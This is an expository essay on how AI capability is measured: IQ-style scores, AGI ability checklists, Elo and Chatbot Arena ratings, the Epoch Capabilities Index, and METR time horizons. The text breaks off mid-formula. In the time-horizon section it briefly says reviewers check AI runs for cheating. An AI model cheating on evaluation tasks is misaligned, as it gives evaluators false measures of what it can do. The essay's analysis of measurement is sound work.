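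"50% smarter" has no meaning on the IQ scale. An IQ of 150 is 50% higher than an IQ of 100 only because test publishers set the average at 100. If they had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 833 and 500, and the higher score would be 67% higher. The step from 100 to 115 also need not be the same size in ability as the step from 130 to 145, because the bell shape comes from the conversion of raw scores to IQ. IQ also has a ceiling, though a higher one than percentiles have. The top-ranked person among 8 billion would have an IQ of about 195, and no higher number corresponds to a rank among living people.

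The website TrackingAI gives AI models puzzles from an online test by Mensa Norway, a branch of the high-IQ society. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on it but 116 on a test that TrackingAI kept offline, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. A person who scores 136 outranks about 99% of people, and one who scores 116 outranks about 86%. The model may have seen the public puzzles in training, or the private test may be harder for it. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026) notes that by May 2026 two models were tied for first at 145 in the Mensa-based ranking. The online test gives no score above 145, so the tie can't show which model is better.

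The site AI IQ, which is separate from TrackingAI, estimates IQ from AI benchmarks rather than an IQ test. Its creator, the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, sorts 12 benchmarks into abstract reasoning, mathematics, programming and academic knowledge. He converts each benchmark score into an IQ with a curve he calibrated by hand, then averages the four groups. GPT-5.5 came out at about 136, the same as o3 on the Mensa puzzles a year earlier, but the two numbers aren't comparable because Shea's is based on his judgment of how hard the benchmarks are, not on a ranked sample of people. On his scale, the best models rose from about 75 in October 2023 to about 135 in early 2026. Different curves would change the size of that rise and any estimate of how many IQ points a tenfold increase in computing adds.

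Even a well-run IQ test would reveal less about an AI system than about a person, because abilities that tend to go together in people are more uneven in AI. A critic quoted by VentureBeat pointed out that GPT-5.5 had saturated MMLU-Pro, an academic test, but still failed ClockBench half the time. An IQ score can show which of two models did better on the same puzzles and, if the scoring is sound, what share of people a model beat, but not whether the model has the other abilities a person with that score would probably have.

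### Adding up ten abilities

One response to this unevenness is to test many abilities separately. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It scores ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and 100% counts as AGI.

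| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people keep changing the criteria for AGI as AI masters new tasks, which makes debates about how far away it is unproductive. A fixed list of abilities with a total score gives people something definite to disagree about. The list specifies kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can replace a benchmark that has become too easy or has leaked. The equal weights are meant to reward breadth. The score covers the abilities of one educated person and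 is not meant to forecast automation or economic effects.

The table of ten scores is useful because it shows that GPT-5 was strong in mathematics and could not store new long-term memories. The total is harder to interpret, partly because it depends on how the scores are weighted. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, but 50% if the three kinds of memory did.

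A score of 100% is also probably higher than a typical well-educated adult would get. A system scores 100% if it passes every task on the list, and the examples include giving the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and describing the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would fail at least one of these. Scores are capped at the human standard, so GPT-5 already gets full marks for reading speed, and reading a hundred times faster wouldn't raise its score.

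Finally, the points do not measure the work that remains. GPT-5 came out about 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher. A straight line through those two results would reach 100% in early 2029, but the method does not ensure that every point is equally hard to gain. An invention that gave models lasting memory could add ten points at once, while the last few points in vision might take years.

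### The same scores, averaged differently

The total is an ordinary average, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind with no long-term memory is not general, however well it does mathematics. The alternative is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p. For n abilities with scores s₁ to sₙ, the average is

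Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary, or arithmetic, average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean (multiply the n scores and take the nth root), and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which the lowest scores dominate. Three imaginary systems with two abilities each show the effect:

| Scores on two abilities | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
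| 50% and 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 30% | 18% |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7%. The measurements come from Hendrycks and colleagues, apart from a small discrepancy that puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58% instead of 57%.

The re-scoring makes a fair point about uneven systems, but the 24% depends heavily on how zeros are treated. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million (0.0001%). This floor greatly affects the scores, although Fourati describes it as small enough not to. Raising it to 1% increases the geometric mean from 16% to about 39% and the final score from 24% to about 36%, yet no memory test could distinguish an ability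 of 1% from one of 0.0001%.

GPT-5's zero on memory storage accounts for most of the gap between its two totals. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, while its coherence-based score would rise from 24% to about 54%.

Fourati also argues that 24% fits better with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, because an easier test could have matched 57% just as well.

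The appropriate average depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model that is excellent at half of someone's tasks is valuable if they can choose which tasks to hand over. But when a job needs every ability, the weakest one can ruin the result. Even then, a workaround may help, as when a model that can't form memories keeps notes in a file.

Neither score is up to date. In August 2026, the web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for their framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% describes a model from August 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*). After the release of GPT-6 Astra that September, he said, "I do think we're there." As *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out, he gave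 no definition, test or threshold, so his percentage can't be compared with the 57%.

Astra's test scores don't show what percent of the way to AGI it is. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office processes. In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, the commentator 吴 (2026) warned against reading Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as "99.9% of AGI."

### Counting how rare a success is

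Romero and colleagues try to build a better scale by measuring how rare each success is among all the people in the world. If a proportion p of people can answer a question, its level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a chosen base. A question at level L is therefore one that one person in Bᴸ can answer. With B = 10, level 1 is one person in ten, level 2 is one in a hundred and level 3 is one in a thousand. Percentiles of 99, 99.9 and 99.99 become levels 2, 3 and 4, so the top of the range is no longer squeezed together. This is a ratio scale of rarity, whose true zero is a question everyone can answer. But a question that one person in 10,000 can answer isn't necessarily twice as hard as one that one person in 100 can, and the levels still run out just below 10, when the one person is the best of 8 billion.

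Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues took questions with known human results and asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do on them. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds who took an international school test could work out a man's walking speed from the length of his paces. They gave the model the question, the 19% figure and a description of the students, and it estimated what share of all living people would succeed, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting and illness.

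The researchers checked the method on a smaller problem with a known answer. They gave the language models the success rate for one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked for the rate in the full sample. For ICAR, a set of word and number puzzles, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. For TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at roughly 0.5 to 0.7. The unadjusted subgroup rates correlated at about 0.83, so by this measure the language models made the TIMSS figures worse. The check covers only the step from a subgroup to the full sample. The scale also depends on the step from the sample to the world population, which remains untested.

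Romero and colleagues did find a problem with an earlier set of scales, ADeLe, which rates 18 mental demands of a question from 0 to 5 and assumes that each level is ten times as rare as the one below. They estimated that the factor was about 32 for volume (how long the work takes), about 5 for knowledge and about 1 for comprehension. By these estimates, about one person in 33,000 would reach level 3 for volume and about one in 130 for knowledge, while higher levels of comprehension would hardly be rarer at all. For reasoning about other people's minds, success even seemed to become more common at higher levels, probably because there were too few hard questions. An AI system at level 3 in two abilities may therefore be exceptional compared with people in one and fairly ordinary in the other. The comparison also depends on the population chosen, since a world population that includes babies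 and people with dementia is easier to beat than one of healthy adults.

### A test with a language model as its reference

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, removes people from the scale altogether. The test, called C-test ONE, consists of sequences to continue. One example begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, and the rule is to take the first letter of each chemical element in order. A small language model serves as the fixed reference, and the difficulty of an item is

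difficulty = cost of the cheapest hint that works + log₂(tokens the reference model writes)

The hint might be "chemical elements." The number of bits it counts for depends on how improbable those words are under the reference model, given the sequence, so an obvious hint counts for few bits and a surprising one for many. The tokens are the pieces of text the model generates while working out the answer. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the solution in this way. The test-maker starts from the rule, so they can create and check items that no current system can solve, whereas calculating a percentile requires people who can already do the task.

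Software generated 151 items and discarded those on which the rule gave inconsistent results, those for which another simple rule fitted the visible terms but continued differently, and those the reference model could not solve even with a hint. With the best of three reference models, 51 items remained. Hernández-Orallo gave them to 12 AI models and found a correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. Part of that correlation comes from the improbability of the visible sequence, which alone gave −0.68. For the ten models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, that score correlated at 0.76 with ability as measured by these items.

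A model's ability is the difficulty at which it is expected to solve half the items. From the published curves, this is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore has 1.8 times Haiku's ability in bits, and it can handle items that need 2⁷³, or about 10²², times as much searching. Both comparisons describe the same result, and neither measures how much more useful the stronger model is. The ratio in bits is fairly stable, between 1.8 and 2 across all three reference models, but GPT-5.6 Sol's ability ranges from about 150 to about 240 bits. The highest value is an extrapolation beyond the hardest item that the smallest reference model could certify.

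This is early evidence from one kind of puzzle, written in English and drawing mostly on Western culture. No people took the test, so we don't yet know where human scores would fall on its scale.

### How wide is the human range?

The width of that range matters for forecasts because if the least and most able people are close together compared with all possible minds, AI might pass from one to the other very quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *My Childhood Role Model* that the village idiot and Einstein have nearly identical brains and are both far from a chimpanzee or a mouse, although people imagine a long distance between the two men. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) also wrote that AI progress is unlikely to slow down at human level.

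The research group AI Impacts looked at how long AI had taken to cross the range of human ability. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the best players, and Go programs took about 30. AI Impacts concluded that the human range looks wide on tasks that people care about. In *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse*, Scott Alexander (2017) tried to reconcile this record with the similarity of human brains. One possibility he suggested was that small faults can cause large differences in performance, just as a car with a broken part performs very differently from an intact car of the same design.

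Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of scale. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, while most adult human brains are within about a quarter of the average size, so by that measure people are nearly identical. Measured by chess skill, mice and chimpanzees both score zero, and all the variation is among people. Neither scale ranks a mouse or a chimpanzee above a person, and there is no special reason to treat either as the measure of intelligence. Whether the gap from chimpanzee to average person is larger than the gap from average person to Einstein therefore depends on the unit chosen.

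The same thing happens within the human range. Suppose an AI system starts level with the median person, improves until it beats 99% of people and continues toward the best of 8 billion. How far it has come at the 99% mark depends on the scale:

| Scale | Median person | Better than 99% | Best of 8 billion | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 50 | 99 | 100 | 98% |
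| IQ | 100 | 135 | 195 | 37% |
| Rarity level, B = 10 | 0.3 | 2 | 9.9 | 18% |

The time AI takes to cross the range doesn't have this problem, because years are a ratio scale. The chess and Go records count against the idea that AI always passes people quickly. But crossing times vary enormously, and they depend partly on how much money, computing power and attention a task attracts. On ARC-AGI-3, the best systems took about six months to go from scoring below 1% to outplaying the median first-time player on most levels. Yudkowsky could also reply that chess programs were narrow tools, and that his claim was about general intelligence. Testing that claim would require a measure of general intelligence that covers mice, people and machines, and none of the scales above does.

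## Elo ratings and statistical capability indexes

The Elo system measures chess skill without a fixed list of questions or a maximum score. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. Each player has a rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. AI researchers use the same method to rank chatbots and a closely related one to combine dozens of benchmarks into one number.

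### From ratings to odds

The Elo formula for player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings and E is A's expected score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the organizers choose. With K = 20, a player with an expected score of 0.75 gains 5 points for a win and loses 15 for a defeat.

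The formula restates a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In their model, each competitor has a strength, s, and

odds that A beats B = s_A / s_B

An Elo rating is 400 × log₁₀(s) plus a constant, where s is strength, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength and ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
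| 24 | 1.15 | 53% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

A 100-point lead means the same odds of winning whether the ratings are 1,200 and 1,300 or 2,700 and 2,800. Elo is therefore an interval scale for the log-odds of winning, as long as the model fits the results. Bradley–Terry strength is a ratio scale, with a true zero for a competitor who always loses. Lewis, who argues against scales of AI capability, including Elo, credits Toby Ord with this point. In a game, "twice as strong" can mean having twice the odds against any given opponent, which corresponds to a rating about 120 points higher.

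Elo points and odds give very different impressions of the same gaps. Suppose a world champion is 1,850 points above the median player, who is 1,000 points above the weakest. In points, the upper gap is 1.85 times the lower one. In odds, the champion is a 42,000-to-one favorite over the median player, who is a 316-to-one favorite over the weakest, so the upper figure is 133 times the lower. Points are the better unit for comparing gaps because they add up. It would be strange to call the upper gap 133 times as large as the lower one when two gaps of 1,000 points add up to more than 1,850.

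### Percentages of a rating

Percentage differences between Elo ratings are not meaningful, because the formula for the expected score uses only the difference in points. Suppose two chatbots have ratings of 1,424 and 1,400, so the first is 1.7% higher. If the organizers subtract 1,000 from every rating, the two become 424 and 400, and the first is 6% higher. If they add 10,000 instead, the first is 0.2% higher. The difference is 24 points in all three cases, so the first chatbot's expected score against the second stays at about 53%.

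Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. These widely repeated figures are percentage differences between ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. The 1.70% lead corresponds to ratings of about 1,385 and 1,362, a difference of 23 points and an expected score of 53%. In January 2024, when the top ratings were around 1,250, a lead of 9.26% was roughly 105 points, or an expected score of about 65%. The American lead did shrink a great deal, but a reader can't tell from "1.70%" that it means winning 53 comparisons in 100, with ties counted as half.

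The 2026 edition described the gap between the two countries as effectively closed and put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026, again using Arena ratings. At ratings near 1,500, that is about 40 points, which gives the higher-rated model an expected score of 56%. The lead was somewhat larger than a year earlier. The 2025 report also compared the two countries on ordinary benchmarks. The American lead on MMLU, for example, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Those figures have the weaknesses of any benchmark percentage, including saturation, but they don't depend on an arbitrary zero.

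### Opponents, draws and voters

An Elo rating describes a competitor's results within a particular pool. Chess engines mostly play other engines, so an engine rated 3,600 on an engine list isn't necessarily 800 points stronger than a person rated 2,800 by the International Chess Federation. Adding 300 points to every engine's rating wouldn't change any prediction about games between engines. Only games between engines and people can link the two lists, and those games become uninformative once the engines win them all.

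Some sets of results don't fit on a single scale. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to exploit the weaknesses of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat it, even though KataGo easily beats amateurs. To match these results, Elo ratings would have to put the new program above KataGo, KataGo above the amateurs and the amateurs above the new program, which is impossible. In practice, the new program's rating would depend on how many of its games were against KataGo and how many against people.

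Draws can also shrink the rating gap between two engines. From the normal starting position, the best chess engines draw almost every game. If the stronger engine wins 2% of games, draws 98% and never loses, its expected score is 51%, and the two engines are only 7 points apart. Organizers therefore start engine games from positions that favor one side. If the stronger engine now wins 30% of games, draws 65% and loses 5%, its expected score is 62.5% and its lead is 89 points, although neither program has changed. Lewis asks whether such tournaments test another part of chess skill or something other than chess, since neither engine would have let those positions arise.

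Luck also affects the size of rating gaps. The better player wins more reliably at chess than at backgammon, so a similar difference in skill can produce a larger gap in chess. A modern chess engine would probably never lose to a person, and its odds against people have no clear limit. Lewis still hesitates to call it infinitely better at chess. The engine wins partly because it finds moves people miss, but mostly because people eventually make a clear mistake and it doesn't.

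Chatbot ratings depend on voters as well as opponents. On Chatbot Arena, a person types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The rating therefore measures how often voters pick a model's answers, given the requests they happen to type. A fluent wrong answer can win if the voter can't check it. In April 2025, Meta advertised second place on the site for its model Llama 4 Maverick, but it had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The public version ranked about 32nd. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch, and that large companies could withhold all but their best results.

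A small lead in votes can also hide a large difference on hard requests. Suppose two models answer 90% of requests equally well, so voters split evenly on those. The other 10% are hard, and only model A can answer them, so it wins every vote. A's expected score is 45% + 10% = 55%, a lead of 35 Elo points, which is slightly less than the American lead in March 2026.

Elo ratings can also exaggerate small differences in capability. If one system solves 51 problems in every programming contest and its rival solves 50, it wins every contest, and its rating lead grows without limit. Lewis gives the similar example of a system that beats another on a programming test 99.9% of the time. Its odds of winning are about 1,000 to one, but nobody would conclude that it is 1,000 times better at programming. Being good at chess is nearly all about winning games, but most work consists of solving problems,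 and narrowly beating a rival matters little if both solved the problem or neither did.

### Treating benchmarks as opponents

The same mathematics applies to tests if each question is treated as an opponent. The system wins if it answers correctly and loses if it doesn't. A system that gets half the questions right has odds of 1 and one that gets a third right has odds of ½, so the first has twice the Bradley–Terry strength of the second. This is the simplest form of item response theory. Its formula for the probability of a correct answer is the Elo formula in different units, with the question's difficulty in place of the opponent's rating.

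The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to whole benchmarks. It comes from the research organization Epoch AI, which developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind and with that company's funding, though the index itself belongs to Epoch. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks so that one can compare models from periods too far apart for any single test to cover. The equation, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

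expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which is its ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%, and α_b is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Two benchmarks in Epoch's data have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
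|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Scores on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, rise gradually over a wide range of model capability. ARC-AGI scores rise steeply among models near the benchmark's difficulty level, but models well below that level score near zero and models well above it score near 100%.

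The method infers the benchmarks' difficulties from models that were tested on more than one benchmark. Suppose every slope is 1, and model X scores 50% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. A score of 12% is −2 in log-odds, so the new benchmark is 2 units harder than the old. Model Y was tested only on the new benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 2 units above X's, and its expected score on the old benchmark is 88%. With real data, no set of values matches every score exactly, so Epoch's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the results. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

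The benchmark scores can't determine a zero or a unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. An early version of the index put GPT-5 at 2.7. The index is at best an interval scale, so percentages of an ECI score are as meaningless as percentages of an Elo rating.

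In November 2026, Epoch switched to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model's capability. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The new method is weaker near the top of each benchmark. It can't use scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. In log-odds, 99.9% is 6.9 and 99.99% is 9.2, and neither is an obvious substitute for a perfect score. Tim H (2026) warned in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the results.

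### The latest values, and where people would fall

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, has the highest score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 174 points, compared with 169 for the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released soon after Claude Fable 5.2, scores roughly the same. The earlier values below are from the older version of the method, but the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

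| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 121–130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141–144 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 159–165 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 169 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | |

The new method also produces statements such as a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. The percentage expresses Epoch's confidence in the order of the two models. It doesn't mean that Astra would do better on 72% of tasks, as an expected score in Elo might suggest, or that the gap is large. With precise enough measurements, the probability could be 99% even if Astra were only slightly ahead.

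How models rank also depends on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an early overall score of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On separate subject indexes, Astra scored a record 170 in math but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The overall ranking would have misled someone choosing a model to write software.

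Some researchers already use ECI differences as distances. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluated language models. The median paper tested models 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time of testing, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. In the 746 papers that stated when the testing took place and used a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. *Frontier Lag* compares the 10.45-point gap with the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the gap 1.3 times as large. Naming two familiar models is much clearer than giving a percentage. A ranking is enough to show that the papers lag behind, but "1.3 times" is correct only if a point represents the same difference in capability everywhere on the index.

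Epoch's index includes only AI models. The equation would work for people too, if enough of them took the same benchmarks, but a single number would probably describe them badly. Suppose a group of people scored 98% on ARC-AGI and 20% on WeirdML. The first score alone would put them at about 164 on the index and the second at about 128, so their combined rating would fall somewhere in between and predict neither score well. Published human baselines are even less suitable because they come from different people on each test, such as scientists on GPQA and members of the public on puzzles. Lewis expects that a common factor would still appear if people took AI benchmarks, but that it would be much weaker than among AI models, which resemble one another more than they resemble people.

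A high score on the index therefore doesn't show how a model compares with a human worker. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Can a point mean the same amount everywhere?

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. When Epoch launched the index, for example, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, another research organization. Lewis accepts that caveat but rejects the claim that the scale is linear, because he thinks the equal steps come from the model's assumptions, not the data.

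The logistic curve is the most visible of those assumptions. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, it makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and the step from 27% to 88% worth three. Other curves can fit benchmark scores equally well and give different distances, as the cumulative normal curve did for tests A and B. Test scores alone cannot show which distances are right.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem by itself, because it changes the details of the graph more than its general shape. To show this, he replaced each model's ECI with its rank, which discards all the distances between models. The ranks and the original scores correlated at about 0.97, and the two graphs looked much alike.

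More importantly, the index also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and slope. Suppose that AI progress slows while new benchmarks become better at separating models of nearly equal ability. Successive models would still climb from low scores to high ones on each new test as quickly as before. If all the curves have the same shape, the software can estimate the steeper slopes and correct for them. Without that assumption, the same scores could reflect either slower progress on finer tests or steady progress on tests like the old ones. Methods such as Mokken scaling let each curve have its own shape, but they recover only the order of the models, not the distances between them. Lewis notes that actual AI benchmarks follow S-shaped curves only approximately.

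Designers do build benchmarks around current models. In 2024, as developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, researchers published many new tests of math, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis finds that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. He suspects that the new tests emphasized what the new models were good at. Because the index gives each model only one capability number, extra success on these tests would show up partly as higher general capability and partly as steeper slopes. Lewis calls the evidence consistent with this explanation but far from conclusive. Steeper slopes could also mean that designers had become better at writing tests.

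The small amount of data limits how well the ECI can be checked. A test for people may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. By Lewis's count, the ECI uses about 50 benchmarks, each treated as a single question, and about 200 models, most of which were tested on only a minority of the benchmarks.

Even if researchers built a set of benchmarks with identical slopes, the index would be a true interval scale only for answering benchmark questions. Lewis's objection to inferring real skill from test skill would still apply.

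As Lewis concedes, AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number summarizes a lot of information. The index also makes checkable predictions, such as an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI for a model at 150. But accurate predictions can't prove that each point on the index represents the same increase in capability. Stretching part of the capability scale and adjusting all the benchmark curves to match would leave every predicted score unchanged. Epoch's version has the advantage of describing the scores with one simple curve for all benchmarks, while the stretched version needs more complicated curves. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing a convention, and early thermometer makers had little more to go on, but this argument is weaker wherever real benchmarks depart from the shared curve.

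The defense supports the graph's steady rise since 2023, but not its bends. The rise would remain under almost any plausible change of curve, as Lewis's comparison with ranks shows. A correlation of 0.97 does not show that the bends would also remain, since whole numbers correlate just as closely with their squares. The small effect of Epoch's switch to a Bayesian method does not show this either, because the old and new methods both use the logistic curve.

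### Has progress on the index accelerated?

Epoch AI has reported several times that the best scores began rising faster. It first found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward, but warned that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Using data from September 2026, it fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning. Record scores rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024.

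The most careful test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight possible trends to earlier data, including a straight line, two separate lines and several curves that keep getting steeper, and checked how well each predicted later scores, mainly over the next six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress. On three measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of math benchmarks), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did better than a single straight line. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. On a fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best and there was no sign of acceleration.

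These checks provide good evidence that the ECI record has risen faster since reasoning models arrived. Whether capability has also risen faster depends on whether a point represents the same amount of capability across the scale, because older models occupy a lower part of it than newer ones. If the index were left unchanged up to 137 and every distance above that level were multiplied by 6/14, GPT-5 would move from 150 to about 143 and Fable 5.2 from 174 to about 153. Every model would keep its rank, but reasoning models would improve by 6 points a year, the same rate as earlier models. Compressing the range just below 137 as well would shrink the one-time jump.

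This would be arbitrary without a reason to compress the scale at that point. Lewis offers a possible reason, which is that the first reasoning models scored about 137 and the new reasoning benchmarks appeared at about the same time. The agreement between three of Epoch's four measures is also less reassuring if all three have the same fault. In the math index, the only benchmark from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the later ones, and Lewis suspects a similar break in the tasks behind the time horizon.

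WeirdML is the most interesting case because, as a single test with a low slope, it should be less vulnerable to this problem. Lewis's explanation predicts its straight line, but Epoch also has a plausible explanation. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training models for such conditions. Only about a year of WeirdML results come from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. One test isn't enough to decide between the two explanations. Results on a wide range of unchanged tasks from before 2024 would help, especially outside math and programming. Those two subjects dominate the measures that accelerated, and they are easy to train for because a computer can check the answers.

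The newest record is inconclusive. Fable 5.2 scored 174, six points above the record of 168 that Epoch's September trend projected for mid-November 2026 and just inside the 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. But the projection used the older method, and Epoch's published score for GPT-6 Astra had risen from 166 to 169 by November, a revision half the size of Fable's lead over the trend. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score notable but caution that it is only one data point.

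## Time horizons

A score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has no unit outside the index, whereas the research nonprofit METR rates AI systems in a familiar unit, hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has an even chance of completing. According to METR's summary, which has the same title, it chose task length because AI agents often had the skills for each step of a task but struggled to string many steps together.

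### From stopwatch to horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as completing a single word of code, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR (2026) enlarged the original suite from about 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

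People then do the tasks while being timed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports about four human attempts for a typical task. METR drops the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), not two and a half. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that have no valid timing, for example because too few people succeeded.

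Next, an AI model attempts each task six times, with tools and within limits on time and text. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the marks. METR then fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for the task in minutes, α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. An even chance means log-odds of zero, so the 50% horizon is

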